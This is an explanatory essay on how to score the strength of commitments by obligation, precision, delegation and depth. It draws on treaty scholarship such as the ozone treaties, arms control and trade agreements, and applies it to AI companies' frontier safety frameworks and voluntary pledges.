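# Scoring the strength of commitments by obligation, precision and delegation

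## What it means to score how strong a commitment is

States and companies make written promises that vary a good deal in how tightly they bind the party making them. An arms treaty may require a government to destroy a stated number of missiles by a stated day, while a corporate code may express the hope that suppliers will treat their workers well. Scoring the strength of a commitment means asking a fixed set of questions about its text and the arrangements around it, then recording the answers as codes or numbers. Social scientists call this coding. Lawyers and political scientists developed this kind of scoring for treaties, and others now apply it to the safety policies of companies that build artificial intelligence.

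*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed a widely used way to describe any rule or agreement along three dimensions. Obligation is how strongly a rule binds an actor, from an explicit denial of any duty to an unconditional legal duty. Precision is how narrowly a text specifies the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or arbitrators, have to interpret the rules, apply them or add to them. An arrangement's legalization is the degree to which it has all three. Each dimension can vary without the others. For example, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any third party.

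### Text, compliance and effect

A rule can be legally binding, exact and applied by a court without changing anyone's behavior. If a town sets a limit of 55 miles per hour on a road where nobody drives faster than 50, every driver complies without slowing down. Abbott and colleagues use a similar case to warn that a precise rule need not constrain more than a vague one, since a sign reading "drive slowly" might bring the traffic down to 40.

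This case separates three things that people often conflate when they call a promise strong or weak. The strength of the text depends on its words and on the court that can enforce them. Compliance is whether drivers stay under the limit. Effect is the difference between how they drive and how they would have driven without the sign. On this road the text is strong and every driver complies, but the sign has no effect.

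The text is scored first because testing whether stronger texts are better kept requires a measure of strength that does not depend on compliance. Abbott and colleagues therefore left compliance and effects out of their definition. They also left out substantive content, because a declaration that its signatories call non-binding can repeat a treaty's content word for word.

A practical reason is that some texts are worded too loosely for anyone to check whether they have been followed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied compliance with eight commitments that AI companies had made to the US government from 2023 on. The wording gave no definite test of whether a company had kept its word, so they divided the commitments into thirty narrower indicators and looked for public evidence on each one for sixteen companies.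 A score of zero was still ambiguous, because a company might have done nothing, or might have done the work and published nothing about it. Whether the commitments had changed anything also remained unclear, and Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report on their actions partly so that outsiders could tell.

Many AI safety promises concern what a company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, and a reader may want to judge the promise before that happens. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) hold that one function of a company's safety policy is to specify practices before risks appear, so that others can examine them. They therefore score "we may consider" below "we will". They assessed twelve companies' policy texts and no other documents, partly because the policies are formal commitments to continuing practice,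 while a research paper may record something a company did only once.

Because of this choice, the scores can mislead anyone who treats them as a measure of conduct. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework promised to share evaluation results. A careful company that writes little would score lower than its conduct deserves. A high score also does not show that the promised process is good, because a company can define a danger threshold clearly but set it too high to catch anything.

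### Treaties, soft law and policies that a company writes for itself

A treaty is a written agreement between states that they intend international law to govern. That intent makes it binding. If the parties have not stated their intent, lawyers infer it from the form of the agreement, its negotiating history and the nature of its commitments.

Soft law covers norms that are weak on one or more of the three dimensions, often because they are not legally binding. The standard example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe. Its terms were moderately precise, but its parties specified that nobody could register it with the United Nations as a treaty. A binding treaty can also be soft, as with the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, where most of the provisions for states are so general that they amount to encouragement. In September 2026, six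 AI developers signed a non-legal pledge with the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", covering internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, placed it within a self-regulatory approach. "Morally binding" is a fair label for obligation in the middle of the range, where there is some sort of duty but no claim that a court could hear.

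Unlike treaties and joint pledges, a unilateral policy has only one party. That organisation writes down how it will behave, publishes the text, and can usually change it without anyone else's consent.

A frontier safety framework is a unilateral policy of this kind, in which a company states, much of it in if-then form, how it will handle severe risks from its most capable AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that promises tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices create and use weapons of mass destruction.

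According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. It was the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 turned a few companies' experiment into a common practice. On its opening day, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

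AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, due in France in early 2025. They also promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how they would keep risks below them. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they gave their reasons in public.

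Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not. It also notes that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The companies that published frameworks have kept revising them. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Outsiders nevertheless have little else to judge the companies' commitments by. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, observes that regulators, auditors and the public use the framework text to find out what a developer has promised, and the European Union and California now attach some legal duties to that text. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies keep to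 their frameworks, because the documents are new, public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists.

### One promise in four wordings

Small changes in wording can make a commitment much stronger or weaker. The promise below and the testing body in its last version are invented.

| | Wording | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "We may consider asking outside experts to test a new model where appropriate." | Starting point |
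| 2 | "We will ask outside experts to test a new model where appropriate." | Obligation |
| 3 | "We will have outside experts test every new model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. They will finish at least 30 days before release." | Precision |
| 4 | "The Northfield Institute will test every new model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and will report at least 30 days before release. We will release the model only if the Institute finds that it lacks this ability." | Delegation |

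No conduct could break the first promise, so even a company that never contacts an expert keeps it. Real texts contain promises that are almost as hard to break. The Seoul commitments ask companies to consider the results of outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and Stelling and colleagues quote the phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary" from Google DeepMind's framework.

The second wording replaces "may consider" with "will", which turns a permission into a duty. But "where appropriate" still lets the company decide when the duty applies, a kind of condition lawyers call self-judging. The new wording also doesn't settle whether the duty is legally binding, so a scorer who reads obligation strictly as legal obligation might give both wordings the same obligation score.

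The third wording specifies which models the promise covers, what the experts test for and when they must finish. An outsider with the test report and the release date could now tell whether the company had kept the promise. The edit also deletes "where appropriate", which removes a way out of the promise and so raises obligation as well as precision. Real edits often change both at once, which makes the coder's work harder than three separate definitions suggest. The edit does not raise delegation, because the company still picks the experts, reads their report and decides what to do about it.

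Under the fourth wording, it can no longer choose a friendly tester or interpret a bad result favorably. Its only remaining power is to delete the sentence before the next release.

The three dimensions need not rise in this order. "We may ask the Northfield Institute to test the model for biological risks by 1 March" is fairly precise but obliges nobody. "We will not release a model that the Northfield Institute considers unsafe" is vague, but the vagueness increases the Institute's discretion, not the company's. Abbott and colleagues make the same point about international bodies. They add that where no such body exists, the actors a vague norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves.

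Common complaints about AI frameworks fit this scheme, though not perfectly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the updated frameworks of five leading companies sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. Missing thresholds make a framework less precise, and missing audits are at least partly a lack of delegation. Unclear decision authority is harder to place because delegation concerns third parties. If the problem is that it's unclear who inside the company can stop a release, none of the three dimensions quite captures it.

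### Codes, scales and sums

The simplest score is a yes/no code, which is 1 if the text has a feature and 0 if it does not. Suppose the four wordings are scored on three features. All four get 1 for mentioning outside testing. All but the first get 1 for saying that the company will arrange the testing. Only the fourth gets 1 for letting an outsider's finding decide the release. The totals are 1, 2, 2 and 3. The second and third wordings tie, though one is far easier to check than the other, because none of the three features concerns precision. Wang and colleagues used yes/no codes to score conduct because narrow questions leave less room for a scorer's own judgement, but they acknowledged that the codes can lose valuable information.

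An ordered scale ranks more than two levels. Zhu counts as a commitment any statement by which a developer commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" down to "may", and can then record whether a new version of a framework moves the statement up or down. Such a scale shows the direction of a change but not its size, because nobody knows whether the drop from "must" to "should" is as large as the drop from "should" to "may". Stelling and colleagues use seven levels, labelled 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. These percentages stand for verbal descriptions, not measured amounts, and the scorers admit that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp.

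The last kind of score is a sum, or an average, which is a sum divided by a constant. If a text gets scores x₁ to xₙ on n questions, and the scorer gives the questions weights w₁ to wₙ, the overall score is

S = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Stelling and colleagues combine 65 criteria using weighted averages. A single figure is easy to report and compare, but it assumes known distances between the steps of a scale, and an ordered scale gives only their order. Suppose two texts are each scored from 0 to 3 on obligation and on delegation. Text A gets 3 and 0, for a total of 3, and Text B gets 2 and 2, for a total of 4, so B ranks as stronger. If the top step is numbered 5 instead of 3, the order of the steps stays the same, but A now totals 5 and ranks above B. Adding also lets a high score on one dimension make up for a zero on another, and promises may not work that way.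 Abbott and colleagues instead coded each dimension as high or low, listed the eight possible combinations roughly from most to least legalized, and warned readers not to treat the list as a strict ranking.

Every choice of questions and weights reflects a view of what makes a commitment strong, and there are at least four such views. One is that strength depends on legal form, so even the fourth wording is weak as long as no law holds the company to it. A second is that strength depends on depth, meaning how far a commitment requires an actor to depart from what it would have done anyway. If the company had already planned to hire the Northfield Institute and obey its findings, the promise is shallow however exact its terms. Another view is that who interprets the commitment matters most, which makes the change from the third wording to the fourth the most important one. The last is that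 rules bind through shared practice, so the promise's strength depends on whether companies, testers and governments keep treating it as a rule.

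## First view: strength is a matter of legal form

On this view, a commitment is strong when it is backed by law. Abbott and colleagues judged a rule by whether it belonged to a working legal system. Many scholars of international relations had concluded that international law hardly mattered because it has no police force. Abbott and colleagues pointed out that almost no international institution passes a test of enforcement, and that even within a country many areas of law have little to do with it.

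"The Concept of Legalization" takes its picture of a legal system from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A parking ban tells drivers what to do. Other rules settle who may pass a parking ban, how to repeal it and who decides whether a driver has broken it. Hart called the ban a primary rule and the others secondary rules, and he defined a legal system as the combination of both. Precision describes only the primary rule. Obligation describes it too, but a legally binding rule brings the secondary rules with it, and delegation puts somebody in charge of applying them.

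### What legal form adds to a promise

A state that ratifies a treaty takes on a large body of law that it did not have to negotiate. It must perform the treaty in good faith even where its domestic law conflicts, and it cannot drop the treaty just because its preferences have changed. If it breaks a rule, it is legally responsible, whether or not any official meant to break it, and it owes reparation for the injury. The injured state may bring a claim and retaliate within limits, for instance by withdrawing trade concessions. International law also allows some excuses, such as necessity or a material change in conditions, which weaken the commitment in the cases they cover but strengthen it in all others.

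Legal form also changes how a government can defend its conduct. Under a binding rule, it can dispute what the text means or whether an exception applies, but it can no longer simply answer that the rule doesn't suit it. The 1992 forest principles, by contrast, are a non-binding statement on the sustainable management of forests. If one country neglects them, another can complain and apply political pressure, but it has no legal claim or remedy.

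A promise with these consequences should be easier to believe. The legal scholar Guzman argues that a soft-law agreement is less credible than a treaty because it represents a lower level of commitment. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, summarise the wider argument that breaking hard law brings a state heavier sanctions or more damage to its reputation, and that where a treaty becomes domestic law, people inside the country can use it against their own government.

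The evidence for this view is weaker than the argument for it. Abbott and colleagues wrote that more research was needed to show whether binding and non-binding agreements lead to substantially different behavior, at least where no strong third party applies them. As indirect evidence, they noted that states take great care over whether a text is binding, which suggests that states believe it matters.

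The definition leaves out compliance, so researchers can test whether legal form affects it. A court with full authority counts as high delegation even if governments ignore its rulings. The definition also leaves out stringency, so a treaty that binds its parties to do very little can still score high on every scale.

### Obligation, from unconditional duty to explicit denial

Abbott and colleagues ranked a set of indicators for each dimension. The obligation scale has six levels, and the highest is an unconditional duty in a text plainly meant to create law. Their example is the article of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations that makes an embassy's archives inviolable at all times and in all places. The treaty uses the language of duty, requires ratification and provides for registration with the United Nations, which are the usual marks of legal intent.

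Next comes the "political treaty". It is binding in form, but states expect each other to abandon it if interests or circumstances change.

The third rung holds binding texts with conditions or exits. A state may file a reservation against a particular clause, or its duty may be contingent, as in the UN climate convention, where parties act only after considering their own priorities and circumstances. The rung also includes texts with escape clauses. The European human rights convention lets governments limit certain rights "when necessary in a democratic society", and a court supervises how they do so. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The withdrawal clause is much softer than the human rights exception because the party itself judges whether it applies, but both are on the same rung.

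The fourth rung consists of binding texts that only encourage action. For instance, members of the International Monetary Fund must "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. The fifth consists of recommendations, guidelines and norms from bodies with no power to make law, such as most declarations of the UN General Assembly. These can sound unconditional, and over time they may influence what states do enough to create customary law. The bottom rung consists of texts that expressly deny any legal intent, such as the Helsinki Final Act and the forest principles, whose title begins "Non-Legally Binding".

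The ranking shows how much this view depends on form. It places a treaty clause under which states "endeavor" to stop a practice above a General Assembly declaration that the practice must stop. Someone who judged by wording alone would probably reverse the two.

### Precision, and who gets to read a vague rule

The precision scale has five levels. Rules at the highest level leave only narrow questions of interpretation, and those at the second leave substantial but limited ones. Rules at the third give the parties broad discretion. The fourth level consists of standards, which have meaning only when applied to a particular situation. At the lowest level, nobody can determine whether conduct complies.

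Many treaty clauses are in the lower half. The labor agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement requires its parties to "provide for high labor standards", and commercial treaties typically promise "favorable conditions" for investment. Such vagueness is usually a deliberate response to the politics negotiators face at home and abroad.

"Standard" is a technical term here, in contrast to "rule". With a rule, such as "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour", the legislature decides in advance which conduct is unacceptable. With a standard, such as "Do not drive recklessly", a court decides afterwards, on the facts of the case, whether a driver broke it. A standard gives less warning but lets the court take account of circumstances. The founding treaty of the European Economic Community used both. Its drafters knew they wanted to stop price-fixing, so they banned it by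 name. They could not foresee every other harmful agreement, so they also banned agreements that distort competition and left the European Court to decide which ones did.

In that setting vagueness did little harm, because the court's decisions gradually made the law more precise. Most international agreements have no such court, so states usually interpret vague norms for themselves, and no legislature can overturn a self-serving interpretation. Abbott and colleagues therefore consider precision an especially important mark of legalization between states.

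Abbott and colleagues offer their "drive slowly" sign, which may slow traffic more than an exact speed limit, as an exception. The sign works only if drivers take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed, and a driver in a hurry can take it to mean the usual speed. Abbott and colleagues expect vagueness to invite that kind of reading in most rules that require or forbid something. They also note that careful drafting can weaken a rule, since it can define a loophole as precisely as a duty.

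### Delegation, to judges and to rule-makers

Delegation needs two ladders, because deciding disputes is different work from making and implementing rules.

The lowest level of dispute resolution is pure political bargaining between the parties. Next comes bargaining within a standing institution, and then mediation or conciliation, where an outsider helps but cannot decide. In non-binding arbitration, the outsider decides but the parties may refuse the decision. The world trade system essentially worked this way before the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in the 1990s. Binding arbitration, as in the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, removes the right to refuse. The top two levels are courts. Those on the lower level have restricted jurisdiction, access or authority to develop the law. Those on the highest level have general jurisdiction, hear cases from private parties and can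 add to the rules as they interpret them, and domestic courts also have jurisdiction. At higher levels, the outsider must increasingly decide by rules, whereas a mediator can broker any deal that both sides will accept.

For rule-making and implementation there are eight rungs:

1. A forum where states negotiate.
2. Statements of what states ought to do.
3. Recommendations, with confidential monitoring.
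4. Draft treaties, with monitoring that the public can see.
5. Technical standards that help states coordinate.
6. Internal policies that bind, and approval for sanctions that states impose themselves.
7. Binding regulations that need a state's consent or let it opt out.
8. Binding regulations with central enforcement.

The World Bank wrote its own policies on environmental assessment and the treatment of indigenous peoples. These policies become legally binding when the Bank puts them into a loan agreement. Its Inspection Panel supervises compliance, often after private complaints.

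A more precise agreement may delegate less authority, because its text leaves a court less to decide. At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for clear and specific definitions of every offense because it wanted to avoid a broad delegation of authority. Bradley and Kelley's *The Concept of International Delegation* (2008) argues that precision indicates high legalization but may indicate low delegation. It also distinguishes eight types of authority that states can hand over, from research and advice to adjudication, and holds that the extent of a delegation depends partly on how independent the international body is. Neither ladder measures independence, so a tribunal whose members owe their jobs to one party could score as high as any other.

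### The eight combinations and their order

The eight combinations of Abbott and colleagues run as follows, most legalized first, with some of their examples.

| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | WTO rules on intellectual property; International Criminal Court |
| High | Low | High | Early European competition law |
| High | High | Low | US–Soviet arms control treaties; Montreal Protocol on ozone |
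| Low | High | High (moderate) | Agenda 21, the 1992 plan for sustainable development, with the UN body that follows it up |
| High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention on ozone |
| Low | Low | High (moderate) | World Bank; UN specialized agencies |
| Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act; technical standards |
| Low | Low | Low | Group of 7; balance of power |

This order gives the most weight to obligation, then delegation, then precision. Abbott and colleagues argue for it only briefly. They call legal obligation "a peculiarly important facet of legalization", probably because it brings claims, remedies, and arguments about text instead of interests. Delegation outranks precision because interpretation by third parties is central to legal institutions. Delegation can also lead to precision, since a court can make a vague rule precise over time, but the reverse isn't true.

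Ranking the weights does not fully determine the order of the table. Suppose a high score is worth 4 points for obligation, 3 for delegation and 2 for precision, and a low score is worth 0. The eight rows then total 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0, in the printed order. With 4, 2 and 1 points, the weights rank the same way, but the Vienna ozone convention, with 4, overtakes Agenda 21, with 3. No other pair can change places while obligation outweighs delegation and delegation outweighs precision. Abbott and colleagues had doubts about the same pair, and wrote that it was "not instructive" to call either row necessarily more legalized without looking closely at the forms of obligation, precision and delegation in each case.

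They also noted that judicial authority almost never accompanies low obligation, so the "high" delegation of Agenda 21 and the World Bank is really moderate and mostly administrative. A reader might therefore reasonably put the Helsinki Final Act above some of the bodies listed before it. They regarded many arrangements with vague rules and strong courts as virtually equal to those in the top row. Because of these reservations, they warned readers against treating the table as a strict ranking.

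There is a deeper problem with any fixed weight for precision. Precision matters little where a court can sharpen the rules and a great deal where the parties interpret the rules themselves. A simple sum cannot express this, but a scorer could let delegation shrink the value of precision. If O, P and D each run from 0 to 1, one such score is

S = 4O + 3D + 2P(1 − D).

Early European competition law and the WTO's intellectual property rules now tie at 7, because precision adds nothing when D is 1. When D is 0, precision keeps its full 2 points, and the Montreal Protocol scores 6 against 4 for the Vienna Convention. Abbott and colleagues proposed no formula, and these numbers are invented, but a formula of this form fits their remarks better than a plain weighted average does.

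The invented promise to let the Northfield Institute decide whether a model is released is precise and delegates a lot of authority, but no law binds the company to it. It therefore belongs in the same row as Agenda 21, though it delegates more than states usually do when they are not legally bound.

### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaties show one regime becoming more legalized. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (Centre for International Law text) is binding, and its central article uses "shall". But the parties must take "appropriate measures" "in accordance with the means at their disposal and their capabilities". They must adopt policies to control harmful activities "should it be found" that those activities damage the ozone layer, and the article does not specify who makes that finding. They undertake research "as appropriate".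 The convention sets no limit on any chemical.

Its procedural articles are much more exact. The parties had to hold their first conference within a year of the convention's entry into force. The secretariat must circulate a proposed amendment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can adopt an amendment to the convention by a three-fourths majority of those present and voting, but it binds only the parties that accept it. A single precision score for the whole treaty would hide the difference between its loose duties and its exact procedures. Abbott and colleagues point out that the three dimensions can also describe separate portions of an instrument, which would be more informative here.

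Delegation is low because the main decision-making body is the Conference of the Parties, where the states themselves meet to review how the convention is working and may adopt protocols. No third party is involved, so the conference adds little delegation under Abbott and colleagues' definition. Bradley and Kelley's definition includes grants of authority to collective bodies, so the conference would count as delegation under theirs.

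Two years later the Montreal Protocol supplied the missing numbers. It first froze each party's yearly consumption of the main ozone-depleting substances at its 1986 level. The original text, in the 1990 treaty series of the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry, later limited production to 80% of the 1986 level and, from July 1998, consumption to 50%. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so anyone with the trade and production figures could check whether a country had complied.

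The exceptions were just as exact. At the 80% stage, a country could exceed its production limit by up to 10% of its 1986 output, partly to meet the basic needs of developing countries. The parties could cancel the 50% stage, but only by a two-thirds majority that represented at least two-thirds of their total consumption. No government could excuse itself on its own judgment, which an arms control withdrawal clause would allow.

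Obligation stayed high, precision rose from low to high and delegation stayed low. The regime kept developing after that. The United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*, which records ratifications up to July 1993, contains a non-compliance procedure and an indicative list of measures against parties that break the rules. Abbott and colleagues judged that this procedure still fell short of third-party dispute resolution, although it appeared to have affected behavior somewhat. Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues describe the related review system as "involving third parties" in their *Introduction* to the same journal issue. The procedure is therefore hard to classify on a scale with only two levels.

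The ozone case illustrates the scales well, but it cannot separate the effect of a more precise legal form from the effect of asking for more. The Vienna Convention contained no cut at all, so when the parties agreed to the Protocol's 50% cut in 1987, they made their commitment both more exact and far more demanding. New scientific evidence on the damage had also prompted the negotiations.

### Why states often prefer softer law

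Abbott and Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), a companion article by two of the same five scholars, uses a finer notation. A capital letter marks a high level of a dimension, a small letter a moderate level and a dash a low one. Three levels give 27 combinations instead of eight. For delegation, a dash covers a consultative body that helps states bargain, "d" covers substantial monitoring, information gathering or non-binding arbitration, and "D" requires strong judicial or independent administrative power. On this scheme the ozone regime moved from {O, –, –} to {O, P, –}, and its later review system arguably brought it to {O, P, d}. Abbott and Snidal wrote no formal coding criteria, because they meant their examples only as illustrations.

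They mainly argue that actors choose softer forms when those forms solve the problem better. Hard law suits cases where cooperation brings large benefits and cheating is likely and harmful. It makes the consequences of breaking a promise worse, and it lets a court or agency later fill the gaps left because negotiators can't foresee everything.

Hard law also has drawbacks, which Shaffer and Pollack set out in their review of the argument. Because a binding text is hard to escape, states bargain over it fiercely and at length. Bargaining is harder when there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, a national legislature must ratify the result or the gains fall unevenly. Hard law limits sovereignty, which governments resist most in sensitive areas, and it is difficult to change when circumstances change. Softer agreements are quicker to conclude and leave room for states to learn and to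 comply in different ways. States may even promise more in them because enforcement is less of a worry. Soft law is sometimes a step towards a treaty, but Abbott and Snidal hold that it is often preferable in its own right.

A higher legalization score therefore does not mean a better institution. Goldstein and colleagues state that the definition does not treat legalization as a superior kind of institution, and Abbott and colleagues mention an argument that more highly legalized trade rules can cause problems for liberal trade policy. Compliance is also hard to compare because states choose the legal form of their agreements. If they reserve hard law for the cases where cheating is most tempting, hard treaties may show more violations than soft ones even though their legal form reduces cheating.

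### How far the ladders can measure anything

Abbott and colleagues acknowledged that none of the three dimensions "can be fully operationalized", meaning that no set of observable tests captures any of them completely. They thought precision hard to measure "except in a gross sense", and in their notes they criticised an earlier scholar, John King Gamble, for using a four-point scale of "concreteness" without describing the points. They described the levels of their own scales, but did not explain how to score obligation when a text fits two levels at once, such as a hortatory treaty clause that also carries a reservation. Later researchers nevertheless wrote coding rules for treaties.

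Some lawyers object to grading obligation by degree at all. Shaffer and Pollack cite Jan Klabbers, who argues that law cannot be "more or less binding" and that soft law is therefore a logical mistake. Scholars who take a more sociological approach, including Martha Finnemore and Stephen Toope, object instead that the formal definition obscures how law works in practice.

Shaffer and Pollack reply that Klabbers and the ladder's defenders are looking at different moments. A judge deciding a dispute must treat the text as either binding or not. Negotiators still drafting it have many more choices, since they can change "shall" to "shall endeavor", add a right to withdraw or leave out the court. Each change makes it easier for a state to avoid the duty later, even though the treaty is still formally binding.

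## Second view: strength is how much change a commitment requires

Negotiators who want an easy treaty can use binding language and include a court, but promise only what their governments were going to do anyway. Such a promise is like a speed limit of 55 miles per hour on a road where nobody drives faster than 50. On the second view it is weak, however high it scores on obligation, precision and delegation.

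Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, called the missing quality depth. Ideally, they wrote, it would measure how much of the benefit of perfect cooperation a treaty captures. Because that is hard to know, they instead used how far the treaty requires states to "depart from what they would have done in its absence". If a treaty limits tariffs or pollution, its depth is the gap between the level it allows and the level there would have been without it. Depth in this sense measures the change a treaty requires, which may differ from the change it achieves.

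### What a high rate of compliance shows

Downs and colleagues were responding to scholars including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, who had found that states generally keep their treaties even though enforcement is rare. These scholars attributed most violations to ambiguous texts, limited capacity, and social or economic changes beyond a state's control, and they recommended assistance and transparency over punishment. Downs and colleagues agreed that states generally comply but did not accept this recommendation.

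They told the story of a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and she counts the mistakes. The counts are about equal, so she concludes that rehearsals do nothing. She does not consider that the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

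States choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high compliance rate could therefore mean that states keep whatever they promise, or that they promise only what is easy to keep.

Downs and colleagues used a simple model to show why easy promises need little enforcement. Two states would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no agreement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. The state that was cheated can retaliate by returning to high tariffs for a while. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut. As the cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits, and even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

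Arms control fits this argument fairly well. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze land-based missile launchers at their existing number, and its successor allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. The United States converted two ships into aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the limit, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than announced. In world trade, states made deeper commitments in the 1990s and strengthened enforcement at the same time by removing the losing party's power to veto a ruling. These are only a few cases, and Downs and colleagues conceded that misleading compliance figures alone do not prove that enforcement matters.

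The Montreal Protocol is the hardest case to fit into both views. Its limits are exact and binding, but Downs and colleagues call it shallow. They cite James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that it codified cuts that polluters "were voluntarily prepared to accomplish", and they add that most of the reductions came before ratification. The timing is weaker evidence of shallowness than it looks, because companies may have cut early in response to the controls they expected.

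### Legality, substance and review

Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguishes three features of an agreement: whether it is legally binding, how deep its substantive demands are, and what structure it provides for monitoring and responding to violations. Raustiala agrees with Klabbers that an agreement is either legally binding or not. Depth and structure vary by degree, but Raustiala divides each into two levels for clarity.

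Raustiala leaves precision out of the scheme, on the ground that its importance depends on the review structure.

The scheme captures differences that a legalization score misses. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a binding treaty to reduce their strategic nuclear weapons. A White House fact sheet, which Raustiala quotes, described it as codifying "deep reductions" that both presidents had announced. If the two countries would have made those reductions anyway, the treaty added legal form but very little depth.

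Raustiala asks how the three features affect one another, and there are reasons to expect trade-offs. Breaking a binding promise harms a government, so a cautious one may agree to be bound only if the promise is easy to keep or nobody will check. Raustiala cites the lawyer Oscar Schachter, who observed that states may be able to reach a non-binding agreement when they can't agree on a treaty. Governments can bargain over review in the same way. Guzman notes in *Design of International Agreements* that leaving out monitoring and dispute resolution makes a promise less credible, much as a non-binding form does, because those procedures expose violations. A government could therefore accept deep cuts in a text that is not binding, or in a binding one that nobody monitors. Downs and colleagues instead expect deep promises to come with enforcement, because such promises don't last without it.

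The same agreement can also be deep for one party and shallow for another. Raustiala thinks powerful states usually shape agreements to their liking, which leaves weaker states with more to change. A single depth score does not show this difference, but assessing every party separately would be "enormously, even paralyzingly complicated".

### Counting provisions in trade agreements

Dür, Baccini and Elsig (2014), in *The Design of International Trade Agreements*, measured the depth of 587 trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009. Two people coded each text independently, and a referee settled their differences. Agreement between the coders, corrected for chance, was above 0.75 for nearly every variable, where 1 is perfect agreement. The dataset is still in use, and its website has a version from September 2025 (DESTA, 2025).

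The simpler of their two measures is a count from 0 to 7. An agreement gets one point if it aims to abolish all tariffs, with limited exceptions. It gets one more for each of these six areas in which it has a substantive provision: services, investments, standards, public procurement, competition and intellectual property. A clause giving foreign service providers the same treatment as domestic ones earns the point for services, but a statement that the parties desire to open their services markets does not. The 1985 agreement between the United States and Israel scores 4. All thirteen agreements that score 7 date from 2000 or later, though two that Venezuela signed in 2008 score 0.

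The other measure uses 48 yes/no variables and treats depth as a hidden quantity that makes each provision more or less likely. A common model of this kind is

P(agreement contains provision i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))).

Here θ is the depth of the agreement, bᵢ is the depth at which it has an even chance of containing the provision, and aᵢ measures how sharply the provision separates deep agreements from shallow ones. Dür and colleagues call theirs a Rasch model, which usually means that aᵢ is the same for every provision, but they describe their provisions as differing in this respect. The choice makes little practical difference, since the two measures have a correlation of 0.90.

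If the scores measure real change, deeper agreements should increase trade more. In the version of Dür and colleagues' main analysis with the most controls, trade five to fifteen years after signature was 47% higher for pairs of countries with agreements above the median depth, and 11% higher for pairs with shallower agreements. But trade between the pairs with deep agreements was already 24% higher in the five years *before* signature, so the later increase from that level was only about 19%. Dür and colleagues interpret the early increase as exporters anticipating the agreement. It could also mean that countries sign deep agreements when their trade is growing anyway.

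Although Dür and colleagues quote the definition of depth from Downs and colleagues, their scores contain no estimate of what a country would have done without the agreement. A country that has protected foreign patents for decades gets the same point for a patent clause as one that must rewrite its law. The scores also don't account for how high tariffs were beforehand, so abolishing a 2% tariff counts as much as abolishing a 40% one. Dür and colleagues had no direct measure of tariff cuts and used the length of the phase-in period instead.

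### Multiplying form by substance

*Understanding the Design of International Environmental Regulations* (Hofmann 2017) combines form and substance in an index of stringency, which multiplies tightness by ambition. Tightness covers legality, precision, and monitoring and enforcement. Ambition covers how far a rule extends the scope of earlier regulation, how much stricter its requirements are, and how they compare with regulation elsewhere. An outline of the project, *The International Environmental Regulation of Maritime Industries*, equates tightness with legalization and ambition with depth.

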